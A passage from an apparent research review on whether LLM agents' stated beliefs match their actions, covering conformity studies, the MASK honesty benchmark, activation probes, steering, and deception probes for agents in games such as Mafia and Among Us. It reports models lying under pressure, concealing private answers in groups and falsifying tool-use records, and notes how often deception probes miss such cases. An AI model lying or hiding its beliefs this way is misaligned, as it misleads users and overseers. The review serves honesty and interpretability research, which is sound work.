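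### Whether stronger models are more consistent

In all these studies, models' stated beliefs or conclusions only partly predicted what they would do. The results differ on whether stronger models do better. Smolin and Wilder found a clear improvement with capability across nine models and three subjects. In the clinical tests, Llama's stated probabilities left out the most information, but the other three models were too close to rank, and the stronger models did no better on the second test.

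Pal and colleagues found that consistency was only moderately correlated with task performance, averaging 0.51 across their experiments. Its average correlation with calibration (how well confidence matched accuracy) was only 0.17. But with seven models, a correlation of 0.51 could easily arise by chance, and so could the difference between the two figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

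The studies may disagree partly because their models differ in age. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, while the strongest models in the later study date from 2026. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since choosing a side and a stake at a given market price is harder than saying yes or no to a threshold. Newer and stronger models probably follow their stated probabilities more closely in simple decisions, but nobody has shown that this carries over to a live game.

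GPT-4o-mini's results give reason to doubt that consistency carries over from one task to another. In the prediction market, it was among the GPT models that bet against their stated beliefs more often than not. Yet in the MafiaScope games of Karpov and colleagues, the villagers it played voted for their own top suspects 83.2% of the time. Voting for a top suspect requires no calculation with odds, and players have often already named someone in the discussion. A model's record in another task is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much of its gap in Mafia is ordinary error.

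## Private and public answers under group pressure

Agents in social deduction games vote and speak in front of the other players, whereas agents that bet on forecasts or diagnose patients have no audience. An audience alone may make an agent say something different from what it thinks. Three studies from 2026 put language models in groups without hidden roles and compared their private answers with their public ones.

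Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, when someone goes along with a group without changing their mind, from private acceptance, when they come to agree with it. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often repeated a wrong answer that everyone before them had given. Studies of such majorities mostly find compliance, with people keeping their own answer in private. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Timur Kuran used "preference falsification" for misstating one's preferences under social pressure. A villager is complying if it votes with the majority for a player other than its own top suspect. If the majority has persuaded it, its vote matches its belief.

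### Agents told to disagree in private

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) placed 20 agents in each of 100 scenarios, such as a staff meeting about a compulsory return to the office. Sixteen agents were given a private belief opposing the policy, and four were given a belief supporting it. The 16 dissenters' prompts also included a reason why everyone else seemed to approve and the goal "Share your thoughts while fitting in". Before the discussion, each agent stated its true opinion in private. Eight randomly chosen agents then spoke in each of two rounds.

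A program scored the public statements by keywords and counted a dissenter as conforming if its statement scored neutral or supportive. Across eight models, the share of dissenters that conformed ranged from 64.2% (GPT-4o-mini) to 93.7% (Kimi-K2.7).

Agents may have conformed because the prompt told them to fit in, so YS removed that goal and the description of what the others seemed to think. The average conformity rate fell from 85% to 72%. Llama 3.3 70B's rate dropped from 92.1% to 52.4%, while Kimi-K2.7's barely changed and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose. YS concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction rather than the instructions. But the prompt template also describes who backs the policy, and YS had required those descriptions to make dissent socially risky. In a scenario about banning petrol leaf blowers, agents read that opposition "could look like being anti-environment". Removing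 the goal and the description of the others' views would leave that pressure in place.

Counting neutral statements as conformity also affects the results. The dissenters' assigned belief about leaf blowers is that the ban's goal is understandable but its cost and timetable are objectionable. An agent that mentioned only the goal would be omitting its objections, but not claiming to support the ban. The keyword program itself probably didn't inflate the results, since people who judged GPT-4o-mini's statements in 100 scenarios put conformity at 70.1%, compared with the program's 57.8%.

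The agents also misjudged one another's private views. After the discussion, GPT-4o agents estimated on average that 49.4% of the group privately opposed the policy, when the true figure was 80%. GPT-4o-mini's average was 66.1%. YS reports an average of 41.7% for Kimi-K2.7, but it also reports that only 0.1% of Kimi-K2.7 agents guessed below half, and these two figures can't both be right. Like the exaggerated suspicion that agents expected in MafiaScope, this error would encourage an agent to keep an unpopular view to itself.

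If that misjudgement kept the dissenters quiet, correcting it should have made them speak up. YS inserted a message in which one member voiced serious doubts and asked whether anyone else shared them. Opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of GPT-4o's scenarios, but in no more than 26% for any other model. In a stronger version, the member announced that an anonymous poll had found 80% of the group opposed. The share of GPT-4o's scenarios with a rise that large fell to 25%, and GPT-4o-mini's was 8%. The agents may not have believed the poll. If they did, fear of being the only dissenter is a poor explanation for their silence.

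### Comments that hint at a consensus

In *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026), the agents formed their own judgements. Four agents running on the same model read a case from a field such as financial compliance or hiring and chose to proceed, block it, or defer it for review. Each of the 480 cases had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. In one case, a client wants to move $5 million through several new anonymous wallets. The correct decision is to defer, but scripted comments from colleagues hint at approval, such as one noting that the client has supplied all the required documents.

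The study compared five conditions. Agents decided alone, after these ambiguous comments, after neutral comments about weighing the facts, after reading that a majority supported the wrong answer, or after seeing the comments together with the other agents' private decisions. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for five of the nine models:

| Model | Alone | Ambiguous comments | Neutral comments | Stated majority | Private decisions revealed |
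|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6 | 61.2 | 75.2 | 65.5 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7 | 66.0 | 74.9 | 66.3 | 78.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1 | 57.9 | 81.1 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 59.8 | 57.2 | 34.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.0 | 29.2 | 72.8 | 26.1 | 77.1 |

Ambiguous comments lowered accuracy in all nine models. Neutral comments changed it by less than five points in eight of them, so extra text alone doesn't explain the fall. The exception, Llama, did slightly worse after neutral comments than after ambiguous ones, so its errors may have little to do with social pressure.

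Sheshanarayana and colleagues suspected that agents follow what they think the others privately believe. After the ambiguous comments, each agent also guessed the group's private decision. The models guessed wrong between 55.6% and 77.1% of the time, compared with two-thirds for random guessing among three options. Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest error rate but switched most often, changing from the correct answer to the suggested wrong one in 42.2% of its decisions. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest error rate and switched in 11.2%. Misjudging the group therefore doesn't explain which models switched more often, and Sheshanarayana and colleagues accept that their totals can't show whether it caused any particular switch.

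Each agent gave its private decision before it saw any comments and was never asked for it again. The comments included reasons that might have changed an agent's mind, such as the client's complete paperwork. The new decision was labeled public, but the prompt did not say that anyone would read it. An agent that had changed its mind would therefore have left the same record as one that was hiding its real view.

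Accuracy usually recovered once agents saw the others' private decisions. The agents may have corrected a false belief about what the others thought, or they may have copied their peers, which would also have restored accuracy because most of those private decisions were right.

### A falsehood that agents accept but seldom repeat

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents running on the same model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three agents had instructions to keep arguing for a false answer, and nobody warned the others. After every round, the program asked each of the other agents the same question in a separate call that did not appear in the chat. The study used 143 questions and six models.

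Without an adversary, 0.6% of the ordinary agents privately gave the false answer at the end. One adversary raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three adversaries, ordinary agents that had already encountered the claim gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in 19.7%.

One group discussed the birthplace of the painter Jan van de Cappelle, who was born in Amsterdam. The adversaries insisted he was born in Orchies. An agent called Grace privately answered "Orchies" before and after the second round, but in the chat it only remarked on how many others had come across Amsterdam and asked about the discrepancy.

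In 87.7% of the turns followed by a false private answer, the agent had already given that answer before the round, which suggests that most of these answers didn't come from a change of mind between speaking and answering in private. The private question told agents to draw on what the group had discussed, so they might have been summarising the conversation. Huang and colleagues therefore asked again for the answer that each agent itself believed. Agents kept 86.4% of their false answers and went back to the true answer in 9.1% of cases. Hiding from agents which earlier messages were their own made no difference, so they weren't just staying consistent with what they had said in public.

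The chat never required agents to give an answer, which might explain why so few endorsed the false one. Yet agents that privately held the true answer were more forthcoming. They rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns, while agents that privately held the false answer endorsed it in only 34.3%. A language model labelled the chat messages, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed implicit endorsements. If it did, the real difference between private and public answers is smaller than it looks.

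### Why the results seem to conflict

In the studies by YS and by Sheshanarayana and colleagues, agents publicly abandon their private judgement. In the study by Huang and colleagues, agents' private judgement changes more than their public statements show. The choice of model can't fully explain this difference, because GPT-OSS-120B shows both patterns. In YS's scenarios, 91.9% of its dissenters conformed in public, and in the factual discussions it privately gave up 80% of the well-known facts it had known at the start.

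The findings conflict partly because the researchers asked agents for their own views at different times. Only Huang and colleagues asked after the pressure began. YS had agents estimate the group's opinion after the discussion but didn't ask again for their own, so some of the "conforming" dissenters may have changed their minds. The results of the other two studies are therefore compatible with considerable private acceptance of the group's view.

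The studies also score vague statements differently. YS counts a neutral remark as conformity, while Huang and colleagues don't count hedging or changing the subject as endorsing the claim. In their discussions, agents that privately held the true answer endorsed the false one in 2.3% of turns. A rule like YS's would count every turn in which such an agent failed to reject the false claim, raising the figure to 38.1%. That is still below YS's lowest rate, but it removes much of the apparent contradiction between the studies.

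The remaining difference probably has more to do with where the beliefs came from. The prompt gave YS's dissenters their opinion, and they reread it every time they spoke, so the belief was hard to lose. It was also closer to an instruction than to a judgement, and it competed with a separate instruction to fit in. In the factual discussions, nothing in the prompt supported the true answer, while the adversaries repeated the false one round after round.

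The task may matter too, because an agent has more reason to change its mind about a fact than about a preference. A colleague who confidently tells you where a painter was born has given you some evidence about the birthplace, but a colleague's enthusiasm for working in the office is no evidence that you would enjoy it.

A third possibility comes from human studies, in which persistent minorities tend to change private judgements more than public behaviour, while majorities mostly produce compliance. Three adversaries in a group of ten are a minority, and if about 20% of the other seven agents endorse the claim, only four or five of the ten publicly support it. But when Huang and colleagues paired one adversary with one ordinary agent, the ordinary agent ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% for ordinary agents in groups of ten with one adversary. Neither member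 of a pair is in the minority, so repeating a claim seems to be enough to lead an agent to the false answer.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. An experiment could ask the same questions in two conditions, one that assigns the agents' initial answers and one that lets them form their own. It would collect a private answer and a compulsory public answer after every round. If assigned beliefs led to compliance and formed beliefs led to acceptance, the origin of the belief would explain the difference.

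In the MafiaScope games, villagers voted against their own private rankings in 13.7% of their votes in the Russian batch and 35.1% in the full mixed batch. If the rankings were sincere, compliance with the group could explain at most those shares of votes. Most villagers who voted with the group would then have come to share its suspicion, which is closer to what Huang and colleagues found.

### Lies, evasions and missing beliefs

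When we ask a model what it believes, we assume that it has a belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that allows for the possibility that it has none. The pressure in this test comes from the task rather than a group. For example, a prompt may ask the model to write a press statement for an employer who would benefit from a falsehood.

In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model neutrally about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record "no belief". Otherwise, they compare the model's belief with what it wrote under pressure and count a contradiction as a lie. The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies.

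In early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but were not more honest. Later results are much better for some models:

- Scale AI's *MASK* (2025), a leaderboard that uses 500 unpublished examples, already had a top honesty score of 96.1% in September 2025. A later edition, Scale Labs' *MASK*, has a top score of 96.3%, while its lowest scores are around 42%.
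- *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 90.3%.
- xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 lied in 71.9% of cases in 2025, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, which points out that the company's own limit was 50%. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that training a model to be honest reduces its rate of lying.

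A score of 96% includes cases where the model evaded the question or had no clear belief, since neither counts as a lie. Scale Labs reports that models did one or the other in roughly 25% to 35% of cases. If that range holds for the leading model, it stated its belief openly in at most 71% of cases. In a forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of the researchers explained that leaving out the "no belief" cases would mean comparing models on different examples. They also calculated the scores without those cases and got similar overall results.

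The same choice would arise in Mafia. Suppose 40 of 100 votes come from villagers with no stable top suspect, and 45 of the other 60 match the voter's belief. The match rate is 75% if the researcher excludes the 40 votes and 85% if the researcher counts them as "no gap", the way MASK treats missing beliefs.

Requiring the same answer three times would also remove many villagers who have a real but uncertain suspicion. An agent that names Ana 70% of the time and Ben 30% gives the same name all three times only 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). The remaining votes would come mostly from villagers with clear evidence, whose match rate is likely to be higher. Reporting the unstable cases separately would be better.

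A high MASK score is a poor guide to how a model plays a wolf, because Ren and colleagues deliberately left out role-play and obvious fiction, whereas both sides in Mafia expect lies. One of their checks still supports changing who asks the private question in Mafia. After GPT-4o had responded to a pressure prompt, they asked it a follow-up question meant to take it out of its assigned role, and its answer about whether it had lied matched their labels in 83.6% of cases.

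### What carries over to a vote

Villagers can follow the others, as these agents did, and doing so can be a rational way to vote. They may also change their minds privately before they endorse the new view publicly, but this is harder to hide in a vote. Grace could ask a question instead of committing to Orchies. A villager persuaded by a wolf may say equally little during the discussion, but a mandatory vote would force it to name someone. Its vote for an innocent player would match its new belief, so the match rate would show no gap. The persuasion would show up only if its private answers from before and after the wolf spoke were compared. Public pressure should therefore produce larger gaps in accusations, which players can withhold, than in votes.

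Agents may go along with a false claim in public before they change their minds in private. Huang and colleagues looked at agents that privately held the true answer and spoke first in a round, so no other agent could influence them between the private question and their message. Of those that endorsed the false claim, 27.8% gave the false answer in private afterwards, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. The agents that endorsed it may already have been wavering, so this doesn't show that endorsing it changed their minds. But it is another reason to ask villagers for their suspicions before they vote.

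Agents in these discussions faced no penalty for dissenting, but a villager in Mafia who defends an unpopular player may be eliminated next. Silence that looks like a habit of language models in a staff meeting could therefore be a sensible way to survive in Mafia. However, a villager who keeps quiet about something it knows may lose the game for its side, whereas Huang and colleagues' agents gained nothing by correcting the group. Since villagers have reasons both to speak up and to stay silent, we can't predict from the group discussions whether they would speak up more or less than those agents did.

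Opposing teams should make agents harder to persuade. Huang and colleagues didn't warn their agents that anyone in the group might be lying, but every villager in Werewolf knows that some of the players are wolves. In tests by Yang and colleagues, closed models discounted wolves' accusations unless they trusted the wolf. Where the game reveals each eliminated player's role, villagers who agree on the wrong suspect also soon find out, whereas the agents discussing van de Cappelle never learned where he was born.

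## Beliefs read from a model's activations

A private answer is still text that the agent writes, and group pressure, role-play or the wording of the question can change it. A linear probe estimates the agent's suspicions from the model's internal activations, without asking it a question. This requires the model's weights, so researchers can probe open-weight models but not those that companies offer only as an online service.

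### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for Mafia, a researcher would follow four steps:

1. Play many games and pause each one just before an agent votes.
2. Record the activations of one layer at the last token of the prompt, along with every player's true role, which the game program knows.
3. Use most of the games to fit a set of weights that predicts the roles from the activations. The language model itself stays the same.
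4. Test those weights on games that played no part in the fitting.

The last token is a sensible place to look because the model computes the first word of its reply there, so any information that affects that word has to reach this point. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. A real model has thousands of activations per layer, but suppose there were only two, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.5 and 1 and a constant of 0.2. The score would be (0.5 × 2) + (1 × −1) + 0.2 = 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.55 that the player is Mafia.

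A probe that succeeds on new games shows that the information is present in the activations in a form that a simple calculation can extract, but not that the model uses it when it votes. The probe may also have learned part of the inference itself. For example, if Mafia players in the recorded games usually spoke last, a probe could learn to identify the last speaker, and it would pass the test on new games in which Mafia players had the same habit. One way to check is to train an equally simple predictor on the public facts of the game. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's success isn't evidence that the model inferred anything.

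### Probes against verbal answers

Sobotka and colleagues probed Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game. In the matrix games, a model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The poker variant had three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. The third game, The Chameleon, is the closest to Mafia. Four players see a list of 16 words, and everyone except the chameleon learns which one is the secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, then they all vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if it escapes the vote or is caught but guesses the word.

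The four comparisons in which the probes did better were on the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The chameleon comparison covered 230 games, and a random guess among four players would be right a quarter of the time.

Verbal answers did better than activation readings only on the secret word, probably because the activations were read with a cruder method there. Sobotka and colleagues couldn't train a standard probe to choose among the candidate words, which change from one category to the next and have no natural order. They instead measured how closely the activations lined up with the model's internal representation of each word. The result also shows that a model can state something correctly that a particular activation reading misses.

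The verbal answers were at a disadvantage because the prompts told the models to give only the answer. When Sobotka and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, the verbal answers were much more accurate in almost every case. The comparison is incomplete because nobody outside the companies can probe those two models, but the advantage of probes may shrink for agents that reason before answering.

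The study includes the check against public facts for Llama in the matrix games. A simple predictor did nearly as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, a task close to counting past moves. The predictor stayed near chance on the equilibrium and on which of two types the opponent was, while the probe did well above chance, so the model must have computed something about both. An equivalent check for The Chameleon would be harder to build because the evidence consists of words, but it would be useful because the identity result matters most for Mafia.

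Readings may become less accurate over a long game. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in a model's belief with the change that Bayes' rule required. In poker and The Chameleon, the correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by the third turn, and later updates tended to be too small. A Mafia discussion can include dozens of messages, so a probe that works on the first day needs to be tested again on the third day.

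### Pushing a belief and watching the action

To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, a researcher can change the activations and see whether the action changes. This is called steering. Sobotka and colleagues used the probe's own weights as the direction of the push:

new activations = old activations + strength × w

In poker, for example, the researchers pushed the model towards believing that its opponent held a higher card. They counted the push as a success if it moved the model's choices closer to those it made when the opponent really did hold a higher card. A useless push would succeed about half the time by chance.

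Steering moved the model towards the target in around 70% of trials in the matrix games and close to 50% for gpt-oss 20B in poker. The beliefs therefore had some influence on actions, but not reliably. These rates could understate that influence, because the direction that best predicts a belief may not be the one the model uses when acting on it. In The Chameleon, the model was steered towards different secret words rather than different suspects, so the study did not directly test whether a suspicion changes a vote.

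Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' actions much more than leaving it in the activations, but it did not reliably earn them more points. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues showed Werewolf agents a program's suspicions, the agents' behaviour changed and the village won more often, but the reason for the extra wins remained unclear.

Some of the failures came from a preference for the letter A, not from the model's beliefs. Llama often gave action A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response to the decoded belief, but when B was the best response, its probabilities were lower and widely spread. An earlier version of the study described this as a bias towards the first action listed. Sobotka and colleagues then listed B before A, and Llama still favoured A. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced the bias. GPT-5.4 mini favoured B instead.

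A Mafia agent could have a similar preference for certain names. If it votes for Ana slightly more often than for Ben regardless of whom it suspects, part of the gap between its beliefs and its votes comes from the names. Rerunning a saved vote with the names swapped would reveal this.

Sobotka and colleagues calculate that always choosing the best response to the decoded beliefs would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. This figure gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one, but it still suggests that the weak point was turning beliefs into actions, particularly since the hidden facts remained readable in the late layers, where the model forms its reply.

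One version of the matrix games complicates that account. Its prompt gave two possible sets of payoffs for the opponent and left the model to work out which applied. The opponent's type was harder to read from the activations in this version than in any other, yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%, more often than in the other versions. The models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without representing its type. A model playing a villager might likewise vote for a wolf by following a series of accusations, even if its activations show no belief that the player is a wolf.

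Correlating beliefs with actions across many games is also a risky way to look for a gap. In the games Llama and Qwen3 played, the payoffs changed from game to game, so the best action for a given belief was A in one game and B in another. Even a perfect player's correlation would be near zero, so the models' correlations of below 0.15 don't show that they ignored their beliefs. In Mafia, the vote count also changes which vote is best for a given belief, as with the villager who should vote for its second suspect. A researcher therefore has to compare belief and vote within a single position.

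Newer models do better, at least in easy games. In games with two actions, GPT-5.4 mini could have raised its expected payoff by playing the best response to its stated belief only 8.5% of the time. With three actions, the share rose to 28.1%. A Mafia vote usually offers more than three options, but the calculation is different and the trend may not continue.

### What remains after an agent gives in

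When agents in group discussions dropped a correct answer, their later private answers were the main evidence on whether they had changed their minds. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked at the agents' activations instead. They used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. The middle step, Spain, is called the bridge, and nobody in the conversation mentions it. An agent first answered alone, then answered again after three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

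Ni and Zou used a Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's activations into the words those activations make the model more likely to produce. The lens can't learn the right answers from labelled examples, which removes one of the worries about probes. Ni and Zou measured how often the bridge, such as Spain, ranked among the top 100 entries in a vocabulary of at least 128,000, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated bridge, such as Japan. A result of zero means that the bridge ranked in the top 100 no more often than the unrelated one.

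The readings below come from agents that had given in to their peers. Ni and Zou also ran a version that hid the agent's own first answer from it:

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge reading, visible | Bridge reading, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
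| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

With the first answer hidden, all four models still represented the original bridge while stating the majority's answer. They had no earlier answer to copy the bridge from, so they must have worked it out again from the question. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise rather than a belief. An agent that sincerely accepted Rome might still compute "Spain" because the question is about a building in Spain.

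If the premise still mattered to the agent, strengthening it might bring back the original answer. Ni and Zou tested this by adding the bridge's direction to the activations of agents that had given in. At the most favourable strength, the original answer returned in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated bridge. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and the difference is uncertain. The original answer returned in at most 4% of cases for Gemma and in none for Llama. Pushing the activations towards the original answer itself worked in 66% to 98% of cases across all four models, so the steering technique did not cause the failures in Gemma and Llama.

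Gemma's failure is more informative than Llama's, because Gemma's bridge was about as readable as Qwen3.6-27B's. The information was there, but either Gemma wasn't using it or the push missed the route through which Gemma uses it. The Llama test used agents that could see their first answer, and these agents had hardly any bridge to strengthen.

A low reading is poor evidence that an agent has changed its mind. In a control test, a coordinator ordered the agents to give a particular wrong statement whatever they believed. The bridge reading fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the others, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when the agents had answered alone. The order gave the agents no reason to change their minds, but it may have removed the need to work out their own answer.

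An earlier attempt by Ni and Zou failed for a related reason. They tried to read the agent's preferred answer, a multiple-choice letter, at the point where it stated its reply. When a coordinator dictated the letter, the agent's own choice ranked first in none of 1,000 cases. Just before an agent speaks, its activations may mostly reflect what it is about to say. This is a serious problem for Mafia, where the obvious moment to read a suspicion is just before the vote. If the reading only picks up the coming vote, it will match that vote nearly every time and hide any gap between belief and vote.

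Activation readings were also no more accurate than stated answers when copies of each model debated freely. Ni and Zou took the answer that ranked highest in each agent's activations as its hidden vote. After the first round of debate, the most common hidden vote was correct 69% to 79% of the time, and the most common stated answer was correct 71% to 81% of the time. The stated answer was more accurate in all four models.

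### Deception probes and Among Us

In 2025, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso applied probes to a text version of Among Us. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), they detected deception with linear probes and with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. A deception probe might flag a crewmate's accusation against Ben as insincere, but it wouldn't identify the player whom the crewmate really suspects.

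*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used the same game software to produce some of its 163,016 labelled transcripts, and trained probes to detect statements that a model believes are false. The training labels were based mostly on facts already stated in the conversation. This works well for an impostor's denial, because the prompt states that it is an impostor, but not for a crewmate's suspicion, because nothing in the prompt states whom it suspects. The probes could, however, distinguish two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal, one truthfully and one not. A similar probe might show whether a Mafia agent that privately calls its partner a villager is lying or has lost track of the roles.

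Even an accurate probe can miss most of its targets when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on records of agents using software tools. The probe scored a run with a falsification higher than a run without one about 98% of the time. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsifications when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold was set to flag 1%.

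Suppose a probe with similar rates checked 1,000 accusations in Mafia, of which 50 were insincere. At the looser setting, it would flag about 28 of the insincere accusations and 19 of the sincere ones. That could be accurate enough to compare groups of games, but a single flag would be weak evidence that a particular accusation was insincere.

The activations in that test also came from a different model. The researchers replayed Gemini's runs through GLM-4.7-Flash and read GLM's activations. This is a practical way to detect deception by a closed model, but it would be a mistake to measure a belief–action gap this way, because the probe would read GLM's interpretation of the conversation rather than Gemini's suspicions when it acted.

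### One set of votes, two gaps

No published study appears to have recorded activations, private answers and votes together in Mafia or Werewolf. In an invented example of such data, villagers cast 100 votes. The private answer and the probe give the same top suspect in 60 of them, and the villager votes for that player 54 times. In the other 40, the two give different suspects, and the villager votes for the suspect from the private answer 26 times, the probe's suspect ten times and someone else four times.

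The match rate is 80% (54 + 26) if the private answer counts as the belief and 64% (54 + 10) if the probe's reading does. The gap is therefore 20% or 36% for the same agents and votes.

The 26 votes that match only the private answer may do so because the probe was trained on true roles. It gives the best available guess about who is Mafia, which can differ from whom the villager suspects. If a Mafia player has fooled the villager, the probe may still find traces of the truth in the villager's activations, even though the villager names the wrong player in private and votes for the same player in public with no strategic motive. Counting these votes as a gap would mistake a failure to use evidence for possible dishonesty.

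The ten votes that match only the probe are harder to explain. The villager may have given a false or careless private answer and then voted on its real suspicion, or its answers may vary at random. The probe may also have picked up the name the villager was about to write.

A better target for the probe would be the villager's own suspicion. Sobotka and colleagues also trained probes to predict what a model would say when asked, and these answers were easier to read from the activations than the truth was. In Mafia, a researcher could train such a probe on repeated private answers, then apply it as the agent votes, without asking whom it suspects. The training set would need many positions where the vote and the private answer differ, or the probe could succeed by learning to predict the vote. Suppose the probe still identified Ben as the top suspect while the agent voted for Ana, and pushing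 the activations further towards Ben changed the vote. That would be good reason to think the agent suspected Ben and that this suspicion could affect its vote.

For wolves, the Seer's identity is again the better target, because the prompt already names the other wolf.
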